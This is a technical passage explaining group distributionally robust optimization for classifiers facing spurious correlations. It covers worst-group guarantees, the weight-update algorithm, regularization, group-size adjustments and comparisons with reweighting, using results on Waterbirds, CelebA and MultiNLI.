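Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on CelebA with inexactly chosen groups. They replaced the attribute "male" with "wearing lipstick", which is related to gender but not the same, and added four attributes unrelated to the problem: eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. Together with the hair label, these five attributes made 64 groups. They trained on these groups and measured accuracy on the original four.

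Worst-group accuracy was 78.9% with the rough groups, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the exact groups and 37.8% for ERM. The rough groups gave more than four-fifths of the exact groups' improvement over ERM. The test changed the attribute and added distractors at the same time, so it can't show how much each change lowered accuracy.

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, found cases where group DRO loses almost all of its advantage. A small example of theirs, adapted here to birds, shows why. The images are split into two equal groups, each with as many images on land as on water.

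| | Waterbirds among images on land | Waterbirds among images on water |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Group 2 | 0% | 50% |

If group 1 gets a share w of the total weight and group 2 gets the rest, waterbirds make up w/2 of the weight on land and

w + (1 − w)/2 = (1 + w)/2

of the weight on water. The difference is one half for every value of w. Giving more weight to group 2 adds landbirds on water, which is what a model needs to see, but it also adds landbirds on land, which strengthen the cue.

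Zhou and colleagues tried this on three real datasets. For CelebA and MultiNLI, they deliberately designed poor groups. In CelebA, for instance, they put all 1,387 blond men in a group with 48,749 dark-haired women and 1,387 dark-haired men. Even if that group had all the weight, blond men would account for only 2.7% of it.

The third test used a way of grouping data that someone might choose in practice. The dataset contained about 100,000 tweets with four labels: hateful, abusive, spam and normal. An automatic classifier had assigned each tweet to one of four varieties of English, which gave 16 joint groups. Zhou and colleagues compared these with four groups based on the variety of English alone. In the training data, 60% of the tweets in African American English were labeled abusive, compared with 18% of those in White-aligned English. Raising the weight of all African American English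 tweets doesn't change that 60%, so it can't stop a model from treating the dialect as a sign of abuse.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on the joint groups, averaged over five runs. The last column is for Zhou and colleagues' method, group-conditional DRO, which also raises the weight of the hardest examples inside each group.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO, joint groups | Group DRO, poor groups | Group-conditional DRO, poor groups |
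|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 40.1% | 86.1% | 42.9% | 82.9% |
| MultiNLI | 70.8% | 77.9% | 69.7% | 75.3% |
| Tweets | 34.3% | 56.0% | 35.2% | 48.4% |

With the poor groups, group DRO did about as well as ERM on all three. Zhou and colleagues chose its hyperparameters by accuracy on the correct joint groups, but this didn't make up for training on the poor ones. The tweet result is the most direct evidence for including the label, because leaving it out was the only change to the groups.

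This probably also explains why the lipstick test went much better. Each of its 64 groups contained only one hair label, so group DRO could raise the weight of blond people without lipstick, who include nearly all blond men, without also raising the weight of dark-haired women. In all three divisions that did poorly, groups mixed several labels. Using an approximate attribute seems to do less harm than combining examples that fit the cue and examples that contradict it in the same group.

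### Empty groups and ambiguous examples

Pairing every label with every attribute value can produce groups with no examples. NICO++, one of the image datasets in *Change is Hard*, has 60 classes and six attribute values, so its 62,657 training images are split among 360 possible groups, at least one of which is empty. Reweighting can't help an empty group, as the Waterbirds experiment without minority images showed.

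Park and colleagues tested a milder case with handwritten digits in two classes and two colours. They removed one of the four groups from training, which left groups of 15,249, 11,751 and 3,000 images, so one minority group was still present. Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 44.1%, compared with 9.7% for ERM. On a version with all four groups, where the colour matched the class in 80% of the images, group DRO reached 73.1%, which is close to the maximum because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. The counterexamples in the remaining minority group helped, but they didn't fully make up for the missing group.

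Other examples fit more than one group. Some Waterbirds backgrounds show both land and water. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, let such an image belong partly to each group. They train a second network to estimate the probability P(a | x) that image x has attribute value a. An image with label y then belongs to group g to the degree

Q(x, g) = P(a | x) if g = (y, a), and 0 otherwise.

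A landbird whose background is 70% likely to be water counts as 0.7 of an example in the group of landbirds on water and 0.3 of an example in the group of landbirds on land. Each group's loss is the average over its examples, weighted by these fractions. Training otherwise works as in group DRO. The label is known, so an image is split only between groups with the same label.

Ghosal and Li tested whether partial memberships help by comparing two models that used the same estimated probabilities. One used the probabilities directly, and the other assigned each image entirely to its most likely group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.0% with partial membership and 88.0% without it, and on CelebA it was 90.0% with and 88.6% without. They repeated the comparison on both datasets with five ways of estimating the probabilities. Partial membership was better in nine of the ten cases, by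 one to three points, and equal in the other. Any one of these gaps could be due to chance, but their consistency suggests a small real benefit.

The benefit of partial membership seems to come mostly from handling wrong guesses about the group, and less from handling truly ambiguous images. Group DRO with recorded groups instead of estimated ones reached 90.7% on Waterbirds, about the same as partial membership, although the recorded groups also label every mixed background as either land or water. Ghosal and Li found similar evidence in an experiment with artificial data, where they trained the group estimator on only 100 examples and it was often unsure about the minority groups. Assigning each example to its most likely group gave a worst-group accuracy of 82.8%, while keeping the probabilities gave 90.8%.

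## What does a good worst-group score promise?

Unlike high average accuracy, high worst-group accuracy limits how far accuracy can fall when the group proportions change. The argument comes from distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the theory behind group DRO.

### Why the worst mixture is a single group

Let 𝒬 be a set of distributions that the model might meet in use, known as the uncertainty set. DRO looks for the parameters θ with the lowest worst-case risk,

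R(θ) = max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)],

where E_Q is the average over examples drawn from Q. Nobody needs to know the real test distribution to compute this. As Oren and colleagues point out, R(θ) is an upper bound on the expected loss under any test distribution in 𝒬, so the value of the bound depends on what 𝒬 contains.

Sagawa and colleagues treat the training distribution as a mixture of m group distributions P₁, …, P_m, and let 𝒬 contain every mixture of them:

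Q = q₁P₁ + … + q_mP_m, where no q_g is negative and they add up to 1.

Drawing an example from Q means picking group g with probability q_g and then picking an example from that group. If L_g(θ) is the expected loss on group g, the expected loss under Q is

q₁L₁(θ) + … + q_mL_m(θ).

This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the largest L_g(θ). The mixture with all its weight on the worst group reaches that value. Therefore

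R(θ) = max over g of L_g(θ).

We only need to compare m losses, even though there are infinitely many mixtures. The same argument applies to error rates, which are also averages over examples.

The ERM error rates in the slides by Sagawa and colleagues show how much overall error on Waterbirds depends on the mixture of groups. The first row of the table gives the model's error on each group. The other rows give each group's share in four mixtures and the resulting overall error.

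| | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the group | 0.4% | 21% | 5% | 40% | |
| Training mixture | 73.0% | 3.8% | 22.0% | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| Equal groups | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 16.6% |
| Backgrounds reversed | 3.8% | 73.0% | 1.2% | 22.0% | 24.2% |
| Worst group only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 40% |

The third mixture has as many waterbirds as the training set, but 95% of each class is on the wrong background. The model makes nine times as many errors on it as on the training mixture. The model's error cannot exceed 40% on any mixture of these groups. For a model with a worst-group accuracy of 90%, the limit would be 10%.

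This limit applies to accuracy but not to every measure a user might care about. Suppose a model classifies 90% of each group correctly, and only 1% of the images show waterbirds. Correctly labelled waterbirds then make up 0.9% of the images, and landbirds mislabelled as waterbirds make up 9.9%. Only about 8% of the model's "waterbird" labels are right, although its accuracy is still 90%.

### Why not prepare for every nearby distribution?

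Earlier work on DRO usually defined 𝒬 without groups, as every distribution within some distance of the training distribution. One common measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(Q ‖ P) = E_Q[ln(Q / P)],

which is zero when Q and P are the same. The resulting set is a divergence ball. It seems more cautious than the group version, because nobody has to guess in advance which groups matter.

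A divergence ball lets the weight of every example change separately. On the Waterbirds training set that gives 4,794 free weights, compared with three for the four groups. The ball needs a radius of ln(4,795 / 56) = 4.45 to include the distribution that contains only the 56 waterbirds on land. A ball of that size also includes every distribution spread evenly over any 56 or more training images. One of these covers only the roughly 70 mislabelled birds in the training set, so training for the worst case in this ball means accounting for a distribution in which every label is wrong.

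Sagawa and colleagues call models trained on such sets "overly pessimistic" because they optimise for implausible distributions. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020), which they cite in an earlier version, traces the problem to noise. An example can have a high loss because the model handles that kind of input badly or because its label is unusual for that input. Suppose people label ten indistinguishable photographs, six as "waterbird" and four as "landbird". A model that predicts "waterbird" is wrong on 40% of them. An adversary who can reweight single examples puts all the weight on the four "landbird" labels, which raises the error to 100%.

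Duchi and colleagues avoid this by letting the adversary change how common each input is, but not how labels depend on inputs. In the example, the error then stays at 40%. They note that this assumption can be too optimistic when an unrecorded factor, such as income when predicting reoffending, affects the label differently in different subpopulations. Group DRO allows inputs and labels to shift together, but only by changing the weights of whole groups.

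A smaller divergence ball doesn't solve the problem. Hu and colleagues also studied the smooth losses used in training. For two-class problems, they proved that any point that training on a divergence ball can converge to is also one that ordinary ERM can converge to with a steeper loss. A steeper loss gives more weight to badly misclassified examples, so the model becomes more sensitive to outliers without necessarily becoming more robust to a change of distribution.

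### What the guarantee assumes

The bound covers only mixtures of the named groups. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes group DRO as interpolating between its source distributions, unlike methods that try to extrapolate beyond them. A waterbird on a snowfield belongs to none of the four Waterbirds groups, so scores on those groups don't limit the error on such images. They also don't limit the error on subgroups defined by a cue that nobody has recorded. A model could reach 90% on all four groups and still misclassify every puffin, as long as puffins are a small enough part of their groups.

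The bound also requires each P_g to stay the same between testing and use. For example, it no longer holds if the forest photographs show bamboo in the test set but pines in use.

Jo and colleagues argue that training has a similar weakness, because a small group's training examples often represent it poorly. Their extension of group DRO lets each group's distribution move by up to ε / √n_g, where n_g is the number of training examples and ε is a hyperparameter. On Waterbirds, this allows about eight times as much movement for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. They measure movement with a Wasserstein distance in the network's internal representation, which allows for images that the training set lacks, whereas a divergence ball could only reweight the training images.

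Finally, every group needs examples in both the training and test sets, because the score leaves out any empty group. Even then, a low worst-group loss on the training set may not generalize to new images, which is a serious problem for large networks and the subject of a later section.

Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, extend the guarantee beyond mixtures of the observed groups. They consider data with many groups, such as kidney transplant records from hundreds of centres. They treat the observed groups as a sample from a larger population of groups, and derive a guarantee that also covers unseen groups that the observed ones approximate well. Waterbirds has only four groups, so they can't be treated as a sample in this way.

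### Training on loss, reporting accuracy

Group DRO minimises the worst-group loss, but researchers report the worst-group accuracy. They train on loss because a tiny change in the parameters usually changes no predictions, so the gradient of accuracy is usually zero and gradient descent can't use it.

A low loss does imply a high accuracy. The cross-entropy loss on an example is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct label. If the model predicts a different label, p is at most one half, so every error adds at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the total loss. On any group, therefore,

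error rate ≤ loss / 0.69.

A worst-group loss of 0.1 guarantees a worst-group accuracy of at least 85.6%. But a high worst-group accuracy doesn't guarantee a low worst-group loss, because the loss on a single error has no upper limit.

The group with the highest loss can be different from the group with the lowest accuracy. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 55% on every image in group A. In group B, it gives the correct label a probability of 99% on nine-tenths of the images and 1% on the rest. Group A has an accuracy of 100% and a loss of 0.60, while group B has an accuracy of 90% and a loss of 0.47. Group DRO would give more weight to group A because its loss is higher, even though the model makes no errors there.

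A similar conflict occurs in real data. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, trained models to sort breast scans into four density classes. Each group consisted of exams with the same combination of imaging views. The method with the highest worst-group accuracy, 64.5%, had a worst-group loss of 3.69. A model that gave every class a probability of 25% would have a loss of only 1.39, so on at least one group this model must have been confidently wrong on many scans. Their own method had a slightly lower worst-group accuracy, 62.2%, but a worst-group loss of 1.05. A doctor who sees only the predicted class might prefer the first model, but the second is much safer if the doctor also relies on the stated probability.

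### Noisy and hard groups

Training for the worst group fails when one group's loss stays the highest no matter how well the model performs, as Oren and colleagues found with news text. Unreliable labels can cause the same failure.

Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, produced this failure with a linear classifier and three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples. The same rule determined the correct label in every group, but they flipped 20% of the training labels in the first. Even a perfect model of those noisy labels has a loss of

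−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.50,

while the loss on the other two groups can approach zero. Group DRO ended up training only on the noisy group and ignored the 550 clean examples. Its worst-group loss on test data was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for a method that favours whichever group's training step most reduces the average loss over all groups.

The usual answer is to compare groups by regret, also called excess loss, which is the difference between a group's loss and the lowest loss achievable on it:

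regret_g(θ) = L_g(θ) − L_g*, where L_g* = min over θ′ of L_g(θ′).

Minimax regret training minimises the largest of these differences. Oren and colleagues used an early form of it when they corrected for the difficulty of news text. They estimated each topic's difficulty with a simple model that predicts each word from the one before. This model was good enough because the estimates could all be off by the same amount without changing which topic had the highest regret.

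*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example of the difference. The task is to choose a single number, either 0.3 or 0.6, to predict draws from two sources, with squared error as the loss. Source 1 always produces 0.1. Source 2 produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so no prediction can have an expected loss below 0.25 on it.

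| Prediction | Loss on source 1 | Loss on source 2 | Highest loss | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO gives 0.6, which lowers the loss on the noisy source by 0.03 and raises it on the other source by 0.21. Minimax regret gives 0.3.

Minimax regret can also lead to a worse choice. In another example by Agarwal and Zhang, one model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two distributions, and a second has losses of slightly above 0.5 on the first and 0.4 on the second. The second model seems clearly better overall. But a third model has losses of 0 and 1, so the other two both have a regret of about 0.5 on the first distribution. Minimax regret picks the first model because its highest regret is slightly smaller. DRO picks the second, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably right.

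The guarantee for mixtures also holds for regret. The lowest loss a single model can achieve on a mixture is at least the weighted average of the L_g*, because using a separate model for each group would do at least as well. A model's regret on a mixture is therefore at most the weighted average of its group regrets, which can't exceed the largest group regret. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) proves the corresponding result for regression.

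In practice, nobody knows L_g*. Mo and colleagues estimate it by fitting a separate model to each group and taking its training loss. That wouldn't help with a network large enough to fit every training example. Its training loss could get close to zero on every group, noisy or not, so the estimates of L_g* would be near zero and regret would nearly equal loss.

Konti and colleagues instead estimate L_g* from patients held out of training, then lower the estimate by a margin that is larger for smaller groups. Their method did better than the others at predicting cardiovascular disease from three separate sets of medical measurements, with a highest regret of 0.278 compared with 0.299 to 0.373. It did worse on four heart clinics, with a highest regret of 0.219 compared with 0.178 to 0.201. One clinic had only 123 patients, and the margin cut its estimate from 0.237 to 0.027. The method also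 differs from the others in how it shares information between groups, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of using regret. Separate tests by Konti and colleagues suggest that using regret helps when the groups' achievable losses differ and the estimates are reliable.

Low regret also guarantees less to the people in a group than high accuracy does. A model can have zero regret on patients who had only uninformative tests and still predict poorly for them. Regret is useful for finding where more training could help, but someone deciding whether to use the model still needs to know its accuracy on each group.

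### Why report the minimum and not the mean?

The mean over groups is the accuracy on a mixture in which all groups are equally common. Training on equal numbers of examples from each group targets this mixture, as Sagawa and colleagues note in comparing it with group DRO. A high mean gives only a weak guarantee for other mixtures. With four groups, a mean of 90% could come from 90% on every group, or from 100% on three groups and 60% on the fourth. The guarantee weakens as the number of groups grows. With 64 groups, as in the lipstick test on CelebA, a model could misclassify every example in one group and still have a mean of 98.4%.

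The minimum has the opposite drawback, because it describes a mixture that may never occur. Few users will point a bird classifier only at waterbirds in forests. Jo and colleagues defend the convention on the ground that researchers on spurious correlations usually assume no reliable knowledge of the future proportions. Someone who does have such knowledge can use a measure between the average and the minimum. Hu and colleagues proposed one that limits how far the proportions can move. If p_g is a group's training share, q_g its new share and R_g its error rate, they require

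Σ_g p_g (q_g / p_g − 1)² ≤ δ.

For moderate values of δ, the highest error under this limit is

R + √δ · √(Σ_g p_g (R_g − R)²),

where R is the error on the training mixture. The second term grows with the spread between the groups' error rates. With δ = 0.5, the value that Hu and colleagues used in their experiments, the ERM model from the slides has a worst-case error of 6.8%. In that mixture, waterbirds on land make up 6.4% of the images, up from 1.2%. A developer who is confident that the proportions won't move further than this could reasonably plan for an error of 6.8%, and one with no such confidence should plan for 40%.

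## How is a model trained on its worst group?

Group DRO tries to lower the worst-group loss directly. Sagawa and colleagues write the problem as

min over θ, max over q, of q₁L₁(θ) + … + q_mL_m(θ),

where the group weights q_g are the mixture proportions from the previous section. For a fixed model, the maximum is therefore the loss of the worst group.

One approach is to find the worst group at every step and train on it alone. An earlier algorithm by Oren and colleagues picked the worst groups afresh at each iteration, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. A loss estimated from a few examples is noisy, so the choice can jump from one group to another. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm instead changes the group weights gradually.

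### One update, line by line

Training starts with some set of group weights, usually 1/m each. Every update then has four steps:

1. Draw a group g at random, with equal probability for each group, and draw a training example (x, y) from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by the exponential of its loss: q_g ← q_g · exp(η_q · ℓ(θ; x, y)).
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
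4. Take a gradient step scaled by the group's new weight: θ ← θ − η_θ · q_g · ∇ℓ(θ; x, y).

Here η_q and η_θ are step sizes, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters.

Because of step 1, a waterbird on land comes up as often as a landbird on land, although the training set has far fewer of them. In step 2, the loss is never negative, so the factor is at least 1. A group's weight falls only in step 3, when other groups' weights have grown. It never reaches zero, so a group that was easy early in training can regain weight if the model later gets worse on it. Averaged over the random draws, step 4 moves θ against

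(1/m) · (q₁∇L₁(θ) + … + q_m∇L_m(θ)),

which is the gradient of the weighted loss divided by m.

In practice, researchers train on one minibatch at a time. The code module *experiments.algorithms.groupDRO* computes each group's average loss in the batch, updates all the group weights at once, then takes a gradient step on the weighted sum of these losses. The table shows one such update on the Waterbirds groups, with equal starting weights, η_q = 1 and invented losses.

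| Group | Loss | exp(loss) | 0.25 × exp(loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.10 | 1.11 | 0.276 | 0.15 |
| Landbird on water | 0.60 | 1.82 | 0.456 | 0.25 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.20 | 3.32 | 0.830 | 0.45 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.263 | 0.14 |
| Total | | | 1.825 | 1 (before rounding) |

The new weights raise the weighted loss from 0.49, its value under equal weights, to 0.72, which is closer to the worst group's 1.20. In the one-example version, sampling a waterbird on land with a loss of 1.20 would have raised that group's weight to 0.53 and lowered the other three to 0.16 each.

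Repeated updates multiply the exponentials together. When every update covers all the groups, a group's weight is therefore proportional to

exp(η_q × the sum of its losses so far).

If the losses in the table stayed the same, waterbirds on land would have 95% of the weight after five updates. With η_q = 0.01, this would take 500 updates. The losses normally change, because the model improves on the groups with high weights. The ratio between two groups' weights stops changing once their losses are equal, so training can settle at a point where several groups share the highest loss. The weight of any group with a lower loss keeps shrinking.

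Sagawa and colleagues found that the extra bookkeeping changed running time by less than 5% compared with ordinary training, because both methods spend nearly all of their time computing the loss and its gradient.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Sagawa and colleagues proved that the algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss when the loss is convex in θ. A convex loss has no separate valleys, so gradient descent can't get stuck in one that is worse than another. Let θ̄ be the average of the parameters over T updates, and let ε_T be the worst-group loss of θ̄ minus the lowest worst-group loss that any allowed θ achieves. Then the expected value of ε_T over the random draws is at most

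2m · √(10(B_Θ² B_∇² + B_ℓ² ln m) / T),

where B_Θ is an upper limit on the size of the parameters, B_∇ on the size of the gradient and B_ℓ on the loss.

The bound is of order 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many updates. If all three limits are 1 and there are four groups, it equals about 39/√T and falls below 0.1 after roughly 153,000 updates.

The factor m makes the guarantee much weaker when there are many groups. *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022) treats the problem as a game between one player who picks θ to lower the weighted loss and another who picks q to raise it. Its algorithms improve the guarantee by drawing group g with probability q_g instead of 1/m. The gradient step then needs no scaling, since high-weight groups are already drawn more often. The weight update divides the loss by q_g to compensate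 for drawing low-weight groups less often.

Going from 4 groups to 64, as in the lipstick test on CelebA, multiplies the number of updates needed for a given bound by at least 256 under the original theorem. For the faster of the two algorithms by Soma and colleagues, the factor is at most 16. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on the faster algorithm's rate by more than a constant factor. The choice of algorithm matters much less with the four groups of Waterbirds.

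None of these theorems applies to the networks in the experiments below, whose losses are not convex. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* that most guarantees for DRO are still limited to convex problems. They proved a guarantee for a single artificial neuron with squared loss, known groups and arbitrarily wrong labels. Under assumptions about the input distribution, it ensures a loss within a constant factor of the best neuron's worst-group loss, plus a small error. When labels can be arbitrarily wrong, no polynomial-time algorithm can reduce that factor to 1, even with only one group.

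The theorem of Sagawa and colleagues also applies to the averaged parameters θ̄, whereas they evaluated networks at a particular epoch (one pass through the training data). When the algorithm draws repeatedly from a fixed training set, the theorem bounds the worst-group loss on that set, not on new images. Their experiments showed that worst-group performance on the two can differ greatly.

### Training until every example fits

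Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, and a pretrained BERT on MultiNLI. They tuned the learning rate (step size η_θ) for ERM and used the same one for group DRO.

In the standard setting, the researchers trained to convergence, for 300 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. The image networks had the usual small penalty λ‖θ‖² on the parameters, with λ = 0.0001, and BERT had no such penalty. They then repeated the comparison twice, once with a much stronger penalty and once with far fewer epochs. The table gives the worst-group accuracy in each case.

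| Setting | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
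| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

In the standard setting, both methods classified at least 99% of every training group correctly and did poorly on the worst test group. Group DRO can act only on training losses, and these were close to zero in every group. (Why the fit fails to carry over to new examples from small groups is the subject of the next section.)

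Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO does no better than ERM in this setting. Their results support this on CelebA, where the scores are identical, and on MultiNLI, where they differ by less than a point. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO scored 16.9 points higher, more than six times the standard deviation expected from the limited number of test images. The paper reports one figure per method, so differences between training runs could explain part of the gap. The weights early in training could also have had a lasting effect.

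### A strong penalty or an early stop

For the strong penalty, Sagawa and colleagues raised λ to 1.0 on Waterbirds (10,000 times the usual value) and 0.1 on CelebA (1,000 times). The networks could then no longer fit every training example, and the training objective determined which ones they misclassified.

ERM made its training errors in the rare groups. In the worst Waterbirds training group, waterbirds on land, it classified 20 of 56 images correctly (35.7%). The 36 it misclassified are only 0.75% of the training set. Group DRO gives a group more weight while that group's loss is the highest, and it kept training accuracy at 97.5% or higher in every Waterbirds group. Its worst-group test accuracy was 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, compared with 21.3% and 37.8% for ERM.

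The penalty and early stopping each helped only when combined with group DRO. With ERM, the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by almost 40 points, and early stopping lowered it by more than 50.

With early stopping, the image networks trained for one epoch and BERT for three. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.0% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI. On the two image datasets, its worst-group accuracy was higher on the test set than on the training set, which is unusual. This is probably because the training figure counts predictions made throughout the single epoch, while the network was still improving. In both regularised settings, group DRO had a somewhat lower average accuracy than ERM in most cases, a trade-off that a later section examines.

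For MultiNLI, only early stopping worked. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven penalties on BERT, from 0.01 to 10, and all gave worst-group accuracies similar to or worse than no penalty. They don't explain why a penalty helps ResNet-50 but not BERT.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for very wide, fully connected networks trained with squared loss, a penalty makes a real difference only if it is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. If a penalised model's average training loss still ends up below some small value ε, its prediction on any new input differs from that of an unpenalised ERM model by at most a constant times √ε, whatever group weights it used.

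They illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. With a penalty strength of 0.1, a linear model reached zero training loss and learned the same parameters under ERM, reweighting and group DRO. With a strength of 10, the training loss stayed above zero and the three methods gave different parameters. The theorem assumes that training runs to the end, so it doesn't apply to early stopping. It also shows only that a strong penalty is needed to get a different model, which may not be better.

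The right penalty also depends on the learning rate. Sagawa and colleagues had to choose a new learning rate for each penalty, because the penalty interacts with batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside the network. For the strong penalties they used a rate of 0.00001, which is a hundredth of the standard rate for Waterbirds and a tenth of the standard rate for CelebA.

*Rank2Replace* (Feng, Liao and Lin, 2026) reports a sweep in which the effect of a stronger penalty on group DRO appeared to depend on the learning rate. The sweep trained a small network on fixed image features, used groups estimated by a vision-language model, and averaged the results over four datasets. The stronger penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 53.39% to 58.21% at one learning rate and lowered it from 58.29% to 49.25% at another. The fall is more convincing than the rise, since the three runs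 behind the 53.39% had a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

### Adjusting for group size

Even with a strong penalty, models generalise worse on small groups than on large ones. On Waterbirds, group DRO's test accuracy was 15.4 points below its training accuracy for the smallest group and 1.0 point below for the largest. The smallest group's test accuracy was 84.6%, so the model must have classified all 56 of that group's training images correctly.

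Equalising the training losses therefore leaves the test losses unequal. If L̂_g is a group's loss on the training set, its expected loss on new data is L̂_g + δ_g, where the generalisation gap δ_g is unknown. Sagawa and colleagues approximate the gap by C/√n_g, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a hyperparameter. They then minimise

max over g of ( L̂_g(θ) + C/√n_g ).

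The square root comes from statistical theory, where bounds on the generalisation gap often shrink in proportion to 1/√n. On Waterbirds, C = 2 gave the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

| Group | Training images | Adjustment with C = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.034 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.062 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0.147 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0.267 |

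Waterbirds on land must have a training loss 0.233 lower than landbirds on land to have the same adjusted loss. The adjustment doesn't depend on θ, so its gradient is zero and it affects the model only through the group weights. If the two groups have equal training losses and η_q = 1, each update raises the weight of waterbirds on land by 26% relative to that of landbirds on land. In ERM, the same terms would only add a constant to the average loss, which wouldn't affect training.

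The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, cutting worst-group error by more than a third. With C = 4, it overcompensated and lowered accuracy on the larger groups. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. Sagawa and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the penalty, which had already made the gaps on CelebA more equal. The smallest CelebA group also has 1,387 images, so a given C adds only a fifth as much to its loss as to that of the 56 waterbirds on land. The researchers didn't try the adjustment on MultiNLI.

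C, λ and the number of epochs have to be tuned on validation data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tests group DRO on datasets with 8 training images and 2 validation images in each minority group. It applies the method after ordinary training instead of from the start. The study found that choosing hyperparameters with so few validation images was unreliable.

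### Comparison with reweighting

A simpler way to help rare groups is to fix the weights in advance. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with sampling groups equally, the form of reweighting mentioned earlier. *Contextures* (2025) treats group DRO as reweighting too, but with weights that change during training.

For this comparison, Sagawa and colleagues searched over penalties and stopping times for each method and kept the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set, with the published standard deviations in percentage points. The last column is group DRO's lead over reweighting divided by the standard deviation of that lead, assuming the two methods' errors are independent.

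| Dataset | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO | Lead over reweighting, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (1.9) | 88.0% (1.3) | 91.4% (1.1) | 2.0 |
| CelebA | 47.8% (3.7) | 83.3% (2.8) | 88.9% (2.3) | 1.5 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (1.6) | 64.8% (1.6) | 77.7% (1.4) | 6.1 |

Reweighting provides most of the improvement over ERM on the two image datasets. The standard deviations for CelebA imply that its worst group has only about 180 test images, so group DRO's 5.6-point lead over reweighting on that dataset could be due to chance.

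Group DRO also had more settings to choose from. The researchers tried to limit this advantage by testing the group adjustment at only one penalty strength, but on Waterbirds group DRO still had eight combinations of penalty and adjustment, while reweighting had three penalties. Without the adjustment, group DRO's published scores are 84.6% and 86.0%, both below reweighting's 88.0%, although the two group DRO scores came from fixed settings instead of a search. The adjustment may therefore account for group DRO's whole lead on Waterbirds. Later work on simple balancing, which another section covers, also found smaller differences.

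MultiNLI gives the clearest evidence for group DRO, because the method's lead there is large and does not come from the adjustment. Reweighting did slightly worse than ERM. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that it put too much weight on the rarest group and too little on the others. That group, entailed pairs with negation, makes up 0.7% of the training set, and equal sampling raises its share to 16.7%. But standard models usually do worst on a different group, neutral pairs with negation. Equal sampling gives both groups the same share however hard they are, whereas group DRO gives more weight to whichever has the higher loss.

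### When fixed weights can match group DRO

Could better fixed weights have done as well as group DRO on MultiNLI? For convex losses, some set of weights always can, as Sagawa and colleagues proved. Write the weighted loss as

h(θ, q) = q₁L₁(θ) + … + q_mL_m(θ).

It is convex in θ and linear in q. Assume also that it is continuous and that the allowed values of θ form a closed, bounded and convex set. A standard minimax theorem then says that the order of minimising and maximising doesn't matter:

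min_θ max_q h(θ, q) = max_q min_θ h(θ, q).

Let θ* be a solution of the left side, which is the group DRO problem, and let q* be a solution of the right side. Then

max_q h(θ*, q) ≥ h(θ*, q*) ≥ min_θ h(θ, q*).

The two ends are equal by the theorem, so all three quantities are equal. This means h(θ*, q*) is the minimum of h(θ, q*) over all θ, so the group DRO solution θ* also minimises an ordinary weighted loss with the fixed weights q*.

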